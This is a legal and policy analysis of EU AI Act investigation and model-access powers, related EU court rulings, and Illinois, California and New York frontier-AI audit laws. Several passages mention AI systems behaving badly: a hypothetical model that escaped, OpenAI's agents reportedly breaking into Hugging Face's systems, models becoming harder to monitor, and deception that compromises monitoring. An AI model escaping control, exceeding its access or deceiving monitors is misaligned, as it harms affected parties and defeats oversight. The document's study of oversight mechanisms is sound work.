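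The decision has to specify what the developer must open, so testers who find halfway through that they need something else may need a new decision. The AI Office is already asking how to handle this problem for embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026 for an online workshop on the subject in January, asks how an assessment's scope could expand while it is under way and how to resolve disputes about expanding it. It also asks on what grounds a developer might redact a report or delay its publication. The implementing regulation has no rules on publishing the results of an Article 92 evaluation.

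### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the developer to disable logs of what officials do with the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the developer from seeing the test questions, which it could use to prepare its model and work out what officials suspect.

But a company also uses logs to notice when someone is copying its weights. If the weights leaked after an evaluation without logs, neither the developer nor the Commission could show whether the leak came from the Commission's side. The developer would also have no record of its own to use in disputing the results. A sealed log that neither side could open alone would partly address both concerns. The regulation does not mention one, but the Commission could include it in the conditions of access.

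### Choosing the experts

The European Commission can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. Article 4 of its regulation lets it publish a call for expressions of interest, keep a standing list of experts, and choose from that list without any further procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Picking from the list or the panel is quick, which helps when developers replace their models every few months, but outsiders cannot tell why the Commission preferred one expert to another. The regulation also lets panel members warn about a model and then take part in testing whether their warning was right.

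Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert had with the developer in question or any other developer over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The Commission must take into account the expert's earlier evaluations for it as well, but the regulation does not specify whether these count for or against the expert.

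The Commission only has to take these factors into account, so a contract from six months ago does not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would be impractical. Christoph calls the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models thin, and it is difficult to gain experience with such models without dealing with the companies that build them. Still, 12 months is a short look-back period for someone who may hope for another contract.

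The regulation requires experts to stay independent during their appointment, but no provision stops them from joining a competitor of the developer a month later. The rule is stricter for the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read the Commission's file. They must report any job they take with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end.

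The Commission's experts must follow the Act's confidentiality rules and Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which obliges officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or can use, proper security procedures. The regulation sets no minimum for those procedures, a surprising gap given that experts may handle the weights of a frontier model.

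A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one. It may send "reasoned observations" that the expert lacks the qualities that the Act requires, such as independence. The Commission may then end the appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" the point, and even then it has no duty to. (The provision refers to observations under paragraph 4, which is about confidentiality. It seems to mean paragraph 5.)

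This standard matters most when the Commission has overlooked a conflict of interest that existed from the start. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence has come into "serious doubt", which is easier to show, but only if the doubt results from a material change in circumstances. An existing conflict is not such a change, so the developer has to meet the higher standard.

Objections should arguably be hard to make, because a developer could otherwise challenge one expert after another until the model was out of date, and the Commission would soon run out of the few qualified people. But the developer has to prove a conflict of interest with evidence it may not have, such as the expert's contracts with its rivals. The regulation requires experts to declare their interests but does not give the developer a right to see the declaration. Such a right would make objections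 better founded and add little to the Commission's work.

### Safeguards for fines and for access

The implementing regulation has fairly detailed rules on hearings and secrets. Almost all of them apply when the Commission is preparing a fine.

| Safeguard in the implementing regulation | Before access | Before a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reply first | None | Written reply to the preliminary findings |
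| Minimum time to respond | None | 21 days |
| Sight of the case file | No | Yes, after the preliminary findings |
| Procedure for contesting the disclosure of claimed secrets | None | One week to object |
| Extension of the deadline | Possible if the developer gives reasons in time | Possible if the developer gives reasons in time |

The written reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence in annexes. At the maximum of 4,700 characters a page, that allows 235,000 characters, or nearly 40,000 words. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

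After the developer receives the preliminary findings, it also gets the documents they mention, with other people's secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the rest, and the Commission can require them to read it at its offices. Even these lawyers and experts don't see the internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel. If an alert from the panel led to the evaluation, the developer may therefore never learn how the panel's members reached their view.

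A company must mark its business secrets and justify each one if the Commission asks. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If officials disagree with a claim, or think an overriding interest requires disclosure, they tell the company, which has one week to object. They can then overrule the company in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. This procedure covers information the Commission obtained for proceedings that could end in a fine. Anything testers learn in an evaluation before those proceedings has only the Act's general protection.

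The Commission can act against a model well before any of these safeguards apply. Article 5 allows interim measures before proceedings open, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission can take these measures only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning one that looks sound on a first examination. The regulation sets no maximum duration for such an order and requires no hearing beforehand. A developer might question whether the Commission could give itself this power in a regulation on procedure, since the Act authorised it to lay down "detailed arrangements" and a ban on sales arguably goes beyond that.

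It makes some sense to protect developers less before access than before a fine. An access decision involves no finding that anyone broke the law, and the developer can dispute the test results later if the Commission relies on them. A developer with three weeks' warning and a description of the planned tests could also retrain its model before they begin. But although the Commission can repay a fine it should not have imposed, a later hearing can't undo access, because nobody can recover stolen weights or erase what an expert has learned about how a model works.

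The implementing regulation also has the perverse effect that a developer must refuse access to get a hearing before testing begins. If it refuses, the Commission must give it preliminary findings, access to the file and at least 21 days to reply before fining it for the refusal. Developers can also ask the EU's courts to annul or suspend the access decision.

### A demand for weights, February 2027

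In an invented example, the AI Office has questioned a developer twice about an escaped model already on sale in Europe, found the answers insufficient and consulted the Board. On Monday 1 February 2027, the developer receives an access decision. It requires the developer to let a named outside expert run the weights on an isolated machine at the developer's premises, with logging off, within 14 days. Under the European Commission's regulation, periods begin on the working day after the event, so the 14 days run from Tuesday 2 February to Monday 15 February.

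On Thursday 4 February, the developer objects to the expert because he or she tested a rival's models under contract until June 2026, which is within the 12-month look-back. The Commission can reply that one finished contract does not "manifestly and unequivocally" prove a lack of independence, and the wording of the regulation probably supports that reply. The Commission has no deadline for replying, and the regulation does not state that an objection suspends the timetable, so the expert could arrive on the 15th before the developer gets an answer.

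The developer also asks for more time, until 8 March, because it has to build the isolated machine and make sure no customer data can reach it. It must ask before the original deadline passes, and waiting until the last day would be unwise because an electronic document counts as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges it. The developer sends its request on Monday 8 February and gets the acknowledgement on Tuesday. Officials must decide whether the reasons are solid and whether a delay would harm the investigation. They might allow one more week, until 22 February, and refuse the rest because the public is using the model in the meantime.

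If the developer complies on the 22nd, testing starts three weeks after the decision. The regulation gives the developer no hearing before then on whether the Commission needs the weights. If evidence later shows that the expert was not independent, the Commission can end the appointment, but the expert will already have seen the model.

Suppose instead that the developer refuses. The Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings on Monday 12 April (an invented date, since the regulation sets no time limit). The developer now sees the file and has at least until Monday 3 May to reply. The Commission can't fine it before then, 70 days after the extended deadline, and nobody outside the company has tested the model during that time. Officials could impose interim measures in the meantime only if they could show an urgent risk of serious damage, and they might need the blocked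 test to show it.

The rules therefore place a heavy burden on a developer that complies but, for some months, a fairly light one on a developer that doesn't. A company about to replace the model anyway might accept a fine in exchange for the delay. It could not escape the fine by litigating for years, because the limitation period stops running while the Court of Justice considers the Commission's decision.

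### Access by negotiation and the Commission's own test facilities

No access decision had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the panel had contributed questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It mentions neither an alert nor an access decision. The Commission may have made an access decision without announcing it, since the implementing regulation does not require an announcement.

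EU bodies negotiated the access they are known to have. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in the spring of 2026, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, without getting access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said that the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers started in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

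Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5 in September by agreement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of this access. ENISA did not receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1. It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*.

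When access is negotiated, the developer has a say in which version outsiders test and how deeply, whereas under Article 92 the Commission would decide both. The prospect of an access decision may have helped the talks progress, though there is no public evidence that it did.

Bloomberg reported that the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and later eased the restrictions. The restrictions also complicated the talks, and an access decision might have made the problem worse. If the United States forbade access that the EU had ordered, an American developer would have to break one government's rules. The implementing regulation does not address that conflict, and the developer could do little more than ask for an extension.

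Little is known about where the Commission would run its tests. The German trade site etailment, relaying a report by the technology outlet Heise, wrote that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission would not give details. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

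Where the Commission tests a model affects what it has to demand from the developer. In its own laboratory, the Commission could keep its tests secret without asking anyone to switch off logs, but it would need a copy of the weights and would have to protect it from theft. If it tests at the developer's premises, the weights stay there, but the testers depend on machines that the developer controls. Until the Commission has a laboratory that developers can trust, it will find it harder to argue that demanding a copy is proportionate.

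In October, Virkkunen said that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that the work took talent, expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said about ten companies had received the questions on security. The Commission had sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which suggests that it expects developers to arrange much of the testing themselves.

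Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The organisations, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

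According to Uuk, one of the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic was about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question seems a good candidate for a first evaluation, because a developer can describe its monitoring in a letter but can't report what its monitors miss. Testers would have a better chance of finding what was missed if they could read the model's internal signals while it worked and compare them with what the monitors had flagged.

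## Court limits on the European Commission's demands

Judges have yet to rule on a demand under the AI Act, but they have ruled on similar ones in competition law. Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the European Commission investigates cartels and abuses of market power, lets it require "all necessary information" from companies. Article 91 of the AI Act likewise limits the additional information the Commission can request to what is "necessary". A company can challenge a demand in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. In cases about cement and Facebook, these courts have made the Commission explain what it is investigating but left it wide discretion over what to ask for.

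### The cement questionnaire

The Commission inspected several cement companies in 2008 and 2009, including HeidelbergCement of Germany, and then sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information. In March 2011 it ordered the company to answer a 94-page questionnaire. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the questionnaire covered many transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The company had two weeks to answer the questions about contacts and meetings and twelve weeks for the rest. The Commission refused its request for 18 more weeks.

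The Commission explained in two short paragraphs why it needed the information it demanded. It suspected import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in the markets for cement and related products. The General Court found this wording very general but just clear enough. In March 2016 the Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the Commission's decision.

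A company has to supply only the information an investigation needs, and neither the company nor a judge can tell what that is without knowing what the Commission suspects. The Court therefore held that the Commission must state its suspicions clearly, although it does not have to reveal its evidence or give a full legal analysis. In this case the Commission had only given examples of the products under investigation. It had also described the geographic area inconsistently. One document covered the whole European Economic Area, another covered "in particular" ten countries, and the questionnaire added Denmark and Greece.

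The Court also considered how far the investigation had progressed. Officials may explain less at the outset, when they know little, but the Commission issued this decision more than two years after the first inspections, when it knew enough to be more precise.

The ruling did not limit how much information the Commission can demand. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) pointed out that the Court did not directly fault the Commission for the burden its request imposed. The Court also did not decide HeidelbergCement's other complaints, including whether the Commission could make a company process information for it. The Court might have upheld the same 94-page request if the Commission had explained it better. The annulment came too late to affect the investigation, which the Commission had already dropped because its evidence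 was inconclusive.

### Meta's search terms

According to Alessi (2026), the European Commission's dispute with Meta, Facebook's owner, in *T-451/20* began with complaints about Facebook's classified-ads service, Marketplace, and with leaked company documents that the British Parliament had published. In March 2019 the Commission asked Meta for internal documents by category. It expected many but received only a handful. The Commission then turned to search terms, which leave a company much less room than categories do to judge which documents a request covers.

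In May 2020, the Commission ordered Meta to hand over every document from a set period that three of its executives had written or received and that contained any of a list of search terms. Meta risked a penalty of €8 million a day if it refused. The Commission had already narrowed the terms after talks with the company, but Meta still had to run 2,500 of them and analyse more than a million documents, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court Rules on Protection of Private Data in Competition Investigations* (2023). The terms included common phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023).

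Meta argued that the demand went beyond what was necessary because these terms would inevitably capture many irrelevant documents. The General Court dismissed the case in May 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), a demand is necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it makes the request, that the information may help it determine whether someone broke the competition rules.

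This test requires only that the information be plausibly useful to the investigation, whereas "necessary" ordinarily means that the investigation can't do without it. Because the test depends on what officials could suppose when they asked, a demand doesn't become unlawful if most of the documents later turn out to be irrelevant.

The General Court also refused to assess the demand as a whole. Meta had criticised particular terms as examples and said that it would be unreasonable, if not impossible, to go through every one. The judges reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presumed that the rest were valid. They had good reason not to strike down many precise terms because a few were vague. But Meta objected largely to the number of terms, and judges can't tell whether 2,500 is too many by looking at a few. The approach also favours a regulator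 that writes long lists, since the company has to contest each entry in its first filing.

Meta appealed. One of its complaints, according to the notice of appeal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, was that the Commission could take documents without the safeguards or filters that apply when officials inspect a company's premises. At the hearing in November 2025, Meta told the Court of Justice that investigators were "draining an ocean to catch a fish", according to *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands* (Crofts, 2025). The Court's president, Koen Lenaerts, expressed doubts about how Meta was litigating its challenge.

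In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, an independent adviser to the Court, proposed that the judges dismiss the appeal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta* (2026), he considers that the Commission has a margin of discretion in choosing its investigation techniques and does not have to show in advance that each document is relevant. He also considers that judges should not assess necessity and proportionality by quantity alone. His opinion isn't binding, but Foo (2026) noted in *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands* that judges usually follow such advice. The Court appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December.

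### The virtual data room

Meta had more success with its privacy claim. When it sued in July 2020, it also asked the General Court to suspend the decision. In October the court's president suspended it until the Commission had a special procedure for documents that were unconnected with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data. Foo (2023) reported that Meta's spokesperson later gave personal medical files as an example of such documents.

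The Commission adopted that procedure in December 2020. Meta sends the documents on a separate electronic medium, and the Commission places them in a virtual data room, which only a few members of the investigating team may enter. Meta's lawyers are present while the officials choose which documents to put on the case file, and there is a system for resolving disagreements. Meta may first remove names and identifying details, but must supply the full version if the Commission asks and shows that the investigation needs it.

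The General Court relied on these arrangements when it rejected Meta's privacy claim in 2023. The better protection Meta had won early on removed much of the reason to annul the decision.

A similar procedure would suit the hypothetical dispute over training transcripts. A few officials could read the full set with the developer's lawyers present and keep only what relates to the escape. But the court ordered the data room for private material that had nothing to do with Meta's business, and training transcripts are business records. Rantos also thinks that the Commission may take documents that mix personal data with other information without using the data room, at least if the data isn't sensitive. A developer would therefore have to persuade a court to extend the procedure to business secrets, and the Commission could reply that its officials must keep those secrets anyway. The Commission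 could still offer a data room voluntarily, which would make a broad demand easier to defend as proportionate.

### The same tests under the AI Act

If the courts treat AI developers as they have treated cement makers and Meta, which is not certain, the demand for full transcripts would probably pass the test of necessity. Officials could reasonably suppose that the records would help explain how the model got out, even if most pages show nothing unusual. The developer would gain little by objecting to the volume of records. It would do better to identify particular batches, such as exercises run on unconnected machines, and explain why those could not help explain the escape.

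The duty to give reasons is harder to carry over from competition law. There, the Commission must identify the infringement it suspects, whereas Article 91 lets it question a developer without suspecting one. A request "to assess compliance with Article 55" states a purpose, but one that would justify almost any question about systemic risk. The Court of Justice found much the same problem in the cement decision. A judge who followed that ruling could require the Commission to name the duty it is checking and the risk or incident that prompted the question. A vague purpose would be easier to excuse in the first requests of August 2026 than in the November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because by November the Commission had received documents from both companies.

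Article 94 of the AI Act may give developers more protection than the Commission's implementing regulation. It gives them, with the necessary changes, the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that article, an authority must state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order" and tell the company how to challenge it and by what deadline. Before acting, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

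The implementing regulation provides no hearing before an access decision, but it ranks below the Act and can't take away a right the Act grants. In the invented example of an order to open a model's weights on 1 February 2027, the developer could argue that the Commission should have announced its plan by 15 January. The Commission might answer that the matter was urgent because the model was on sale, or that the structured dialogue had already served as a hearing. It could also argue that Article 18 covers measures against unsafe products, not steps in an investigation. The words "measure, decision or order" seem broad enough to cover an access decision, so the developer has the stronger argument on that last point.

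### Challenging a request that is not a decision

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul an act of the Commission. The company has two months from the day it receives the act, plus ten days under the court's rules. HeidelbergCement and Meta each sued 72 days after the date of the decision they were challenging, close to the limit.

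Both were challenging formal decisions. Regulation 1/2003, like Article 75a of the AI Act, separates formal decisions from simple requests and requires a decision to mention the right to court review, but Article 91 does neither. The Commission could therefore argue that a request under Article 91 is only a preparatory step, and that the developer can raise its objections if a fine follows.

A developer can probably sue over an Article 91 request itself, even one titled "Simple request for information". EU courts look at an act's effects more than its title, and ask whether it is binding and changes the company's legal position. An Article 91 request appears to meet both tests, because the developer must answer or risk a fine. If the developer had to wait for the fine before suing, it could get a judge's view only by first disobeying.

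A recent ruling gives this view some support. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, issued a binding decision in an Irish investigation of WhatsApp. The General Court held that WhatsApp could not challenge the decision. In February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed that, ruling that the decision was open to challenge and of direct concern to the company, as De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges* explains. The ruling helps developers only by analogy, because a binding decision that settles a dispute is quite different from a letter with questions.

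If a request is open to challenge and the developer doesn't sue in time, it generally can't contest the request's lawfulness later, when it challenges a fine. Because it is uncertain whether a request is open to challenge, a cautious developer would have to sue within two months to preserve its arguments, even if it would rather cooperate. That period ended in early November for the requests of 24 August 2026 and lasts until mid-January 2027 for the questions of 6 November. No court challenge to a demand under the AI Act had become public by early December.

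### Court years and model months

Challenging a Commission demand in court does not suspend it, so the developer must still comply unless it obtains interim relief. To do so, it must show that it has an arguable case, that it is likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final ruling, and that the balance of interests favours suspending the demand.

A developer ordered to give the Commission access to its weights could argue that a theft would be irreversible. The judge would want evidence that theft was likely under the Commission's security arrangements, and the Commission would add that the public is using the model in the meantime. As in Meta's case, the judge might prefer to change the conditions of access rather than block it, for example by requiring a sealed log or keeping the weights on the developer's premises. Such an order could come within months, while a final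 ruling takes years.

| Case | Commission or Board decision | First ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeidelbergCement's questionnaire | March 2011 | March 2014, for the Commission | Annulment on appeal in March 2016, after the Commission had dropped its investigation |
| Meta's search terms | May 2020 | Partial interim relief in October 2020; judgment for the Commission in May 2023 | Adviser's opinion on the appeal in February 2026 |
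| WhatsApp's challenge to the Data Protection Board | July 2021 | December 2022, inadmissible | Admissible on appeal in February 2026, with the merits still undecided |
| Meta's designation for Marketplace | September 2023 | June 2026, annulled | The Commission had already withdrawn the designation |

The WhatsApp dates come partly from Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp’s appeal*. The last case concerned the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms. The General Court found that the Commission had not given sufficient reasons, but Marketplace was no longer subject to those duties, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026). The article also says that the EU fined Meta more than €700 million over Marketplace in 2024. Meta's appeal over the documents in that investigation was still pending at the time.

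Developers replace frontier models every few months. In the invented example, the expert starts testing the weights on 22 February 2027. If the developer sued on 4 February and the General Court took as long as it did in Meta's case, the court would decide on suspension around 21 May 2027 and on the case itself in December 2029. The court's president can provisionally freeze a decision within days, before the Commission has replied, and a developer would almost certainly ask for that.

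The interim order would therefore matter more than the final judgment. If the president refuses to suspend the access decision, the tests will be over long before the court rules on whether they were lawful. If the president suspends it until the judgment, hardly anyone will still be using the model by the time the court decides whether the Commission may examine it. The final ruling would mainly guide later demands, as the cement judgment has done. An annulment would also normally stop the Commission from using the test results as evidence for a fine.

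### Nobody to challenge a narrow demand

All these cases began with a company that thought an EU body had gone too far. Article 265 of the same treaty also allows actions for failure to act, but these would be of little use to someone who thought the Commission had asked an AI developer for too little. A private claimant must show that the Commission failed to adopt an act that would have been addressed to the claimant or would have concerned it directly and individually. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, would struggle to show that a request addressed to OpenAI met this test. A judge would also be reluctant to order the Commission to ask for transcripts when it had accepted a summary, because the Commission may choose whom it investigates and how.

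## State audit and disclosure laws in Illinois, California and New York

In the European Union, officials decide what a frontier AI developer must show them, while an Illinois law, SB 315, leaves most of that decision to the developer and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. When the law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared US AI laws that month, SB 315 was the only one that required an outside audit.

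California and New York have related laws without that requirement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, duties and enforcement in the three laws as nearly identical.

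### What Illinois auditors must examine

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test excludes a well-funded newcomer with an equally powerful model but few customers.

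A developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting from January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Illinois has so far avoided some of the European dispute over whether the law applies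 to models that are not yet on the market.

The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but mostly lets the developer decide what to promise about them. An auditor has much more to test if the developer promises that a person will review every alert within 24 hours than if it promises to review "significant" alerts "promptly". The developer therefore partly decides the audit's scope when it drafts the framework, before it has hired an auditor, and a developer that makes precise promises faces a stricter audit than one that makes vague ones.

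The audit doesn't cover Section 15, which requires a company to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor would examine the company's procedure for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe it, but wouldn't have to check whether the company reported incidents on time.

### Access to materials, and disputes about it

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full versions of documents the developer published in redacted form. The word "materials" clearly covers policies, logs and test results, but it may not cover interviews or live use of internal tools. However, the auditor must assess whether the company has given senior staff enough power to carry out the framework, which would be hard to do without talking to them.

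What is "reasonably necessary" depends on what a proper audit involves. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe standards for assessing frontier AI as nascent. An auditor who asks for training logs therefore can't yet cite an established rule that auditors should read them.

The developer may also protect its secrets and security by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These restrictions make theft harder, but an auditor without notes will struggle to show how she reached her findings. The Act does not require the restrictions to be proportionate.

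The Illinois General Assembly provided no procedure for disputes over access. If an auditor asks for the logs and the developer offers a summary, neither can take the matter to a mediator or a state official for a ruling. The auditor can still do several things:

- She can accept the summary. Her report must describe the information she reviewed, so an attentive reader may notice that she never saw the logs.
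- She can decline to certify compliance. The Act's reference to auditing standards gives her grounds to treat missing evidence as financial auditors do.
- She can resign, which leaves the developer looking for another auditor.

The state's attorney general could also sue the developer. The penalties cover a failure to have an audit "as required by subsection (d)". Because that subsection includes the right to materials, a company that withheld necessary materials has arguably not had the required audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just large enough to fall under the Act, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, far below the 3% or more that a European fine could reach.

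The attorney general would probably not hear of the dispute. The auditor has no duty to report it to the state, and the Act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees, not the auditor's. Members of the public cannot sue in the attorney general's place. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under these laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

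### Redaction and what the state may read

In Illinois, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact anything it could withhold from the public, so a private auditor paid by the developer can see material that state officials cannot.

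The Act exempts "any unredacted version" of a report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, along with the auditor's working papers. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain the full text sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit, but they did not require the developer to hand it over.

Illinois took its redaction rule from California's SB 53. Under both laws, a developer may redact a published document only where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Embarrassment is not a permitted ground. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, and must keep the full text for five years. (Illinois developers must keep the full audit report for longer, until five years after the model is no longer in use.)

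A developer has to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify" it. This exception is hard to avoid, because a full explanation could reveal what was redacted. As a result, a reader may learn only that a redacted paragraph concerned cybersecurity.

SB 53 does not provide for an auditor who could compare the published text with the original. In Illinois the auditor has both versions, and checking compliance with the redaction rule is part of the audit because the rule is in Section 10. METR, which evaluates frontier models, provides a precedent. Brundage and colleagues report that it read the full version of one company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. But the developer also redacts the audit report, and nobody has to check those redactions before publication, though the next year's auditor might.

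The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed a developer to publish a redacted safety protocol, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see it with only the redactions that federal law required.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and amendments in 2026 replaced much of the text. The 2025 wording therefore does not reliably show what New York officials may read in full from January 2027. In all three states, officials receive incident reports directly from developers, while the public reads mainly what the companies publish.

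The original New York rule seems better for audit reports. A company's legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets from competitors is a weak reason to withhold passages from an attorney general who must decide whether the company broke the law. Officials might leak the report or lose it to hackers, but Illinois already trusts them with confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models.

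### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI companies, neither of which requires a developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a category of state-recognised auditors called "independent verification organisations". By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what they must show and when they lose it. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what auditors need to understand, but some will help set the criteria for their own employers' auditors.

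The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still want a recognised auditor because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. If the agency recognises a shallow standard, a developer gets the same legal benefit with much less scrutiny.

The other law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting "covered" audits in California starting in January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to contest the removal.

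| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Auditor's right to materials | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" | None | None |
| Payment by the developer | Allowed, but not tied to the result | Allowed at market rates, but not tied to the result | Reasonable pay allowed |
| Must the auditor report gaps in access? | Only by describing what she reviewed | No | Yes, if material |
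| First recipient of the audit report | The developer | Not specified | The developer |

AB 1405 comes closest to dealing with a developer that withholds information. The auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that she did not assess, and any material gap in the evidence, systems or access she had. But she gives this list to her client, which already knows what it withheld. The list would help outsiders only if the client published the report or the agency obtained it while investigating a complaint.

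Legislators also relaxed the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and apply for a job there immediately afterwards.

The California rules may also affect Illinois audits. They cover audits that assess controls necessary for compliance with state law, and SB 53 requires much the same framework as SB 315. An auditor who examines one framework for both states would probably have to register in California and list the gaps in her access. She would also have to keep her supporting documents for ten years, which could be difficult if the developer had used its right under Illinois law to stop her from copying anything.

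DLA Piper describes a similar federal proposal, a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". The federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them. Licensing would let the government remove lenient auditors, but developers would still hire their own auditors.

Illinois officials may designate a federal law that developers can follow instead of the state Act, provided that the federal law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Congress could still override the state Act with a weaker law.

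### How deep a lawful audit can go

None of these laws specifies how thorough an audit must be, so two lawful audits could differ as much as the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor typically sees | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, the company's written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, concealment |
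| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in systems she did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, training data, any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

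The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible.

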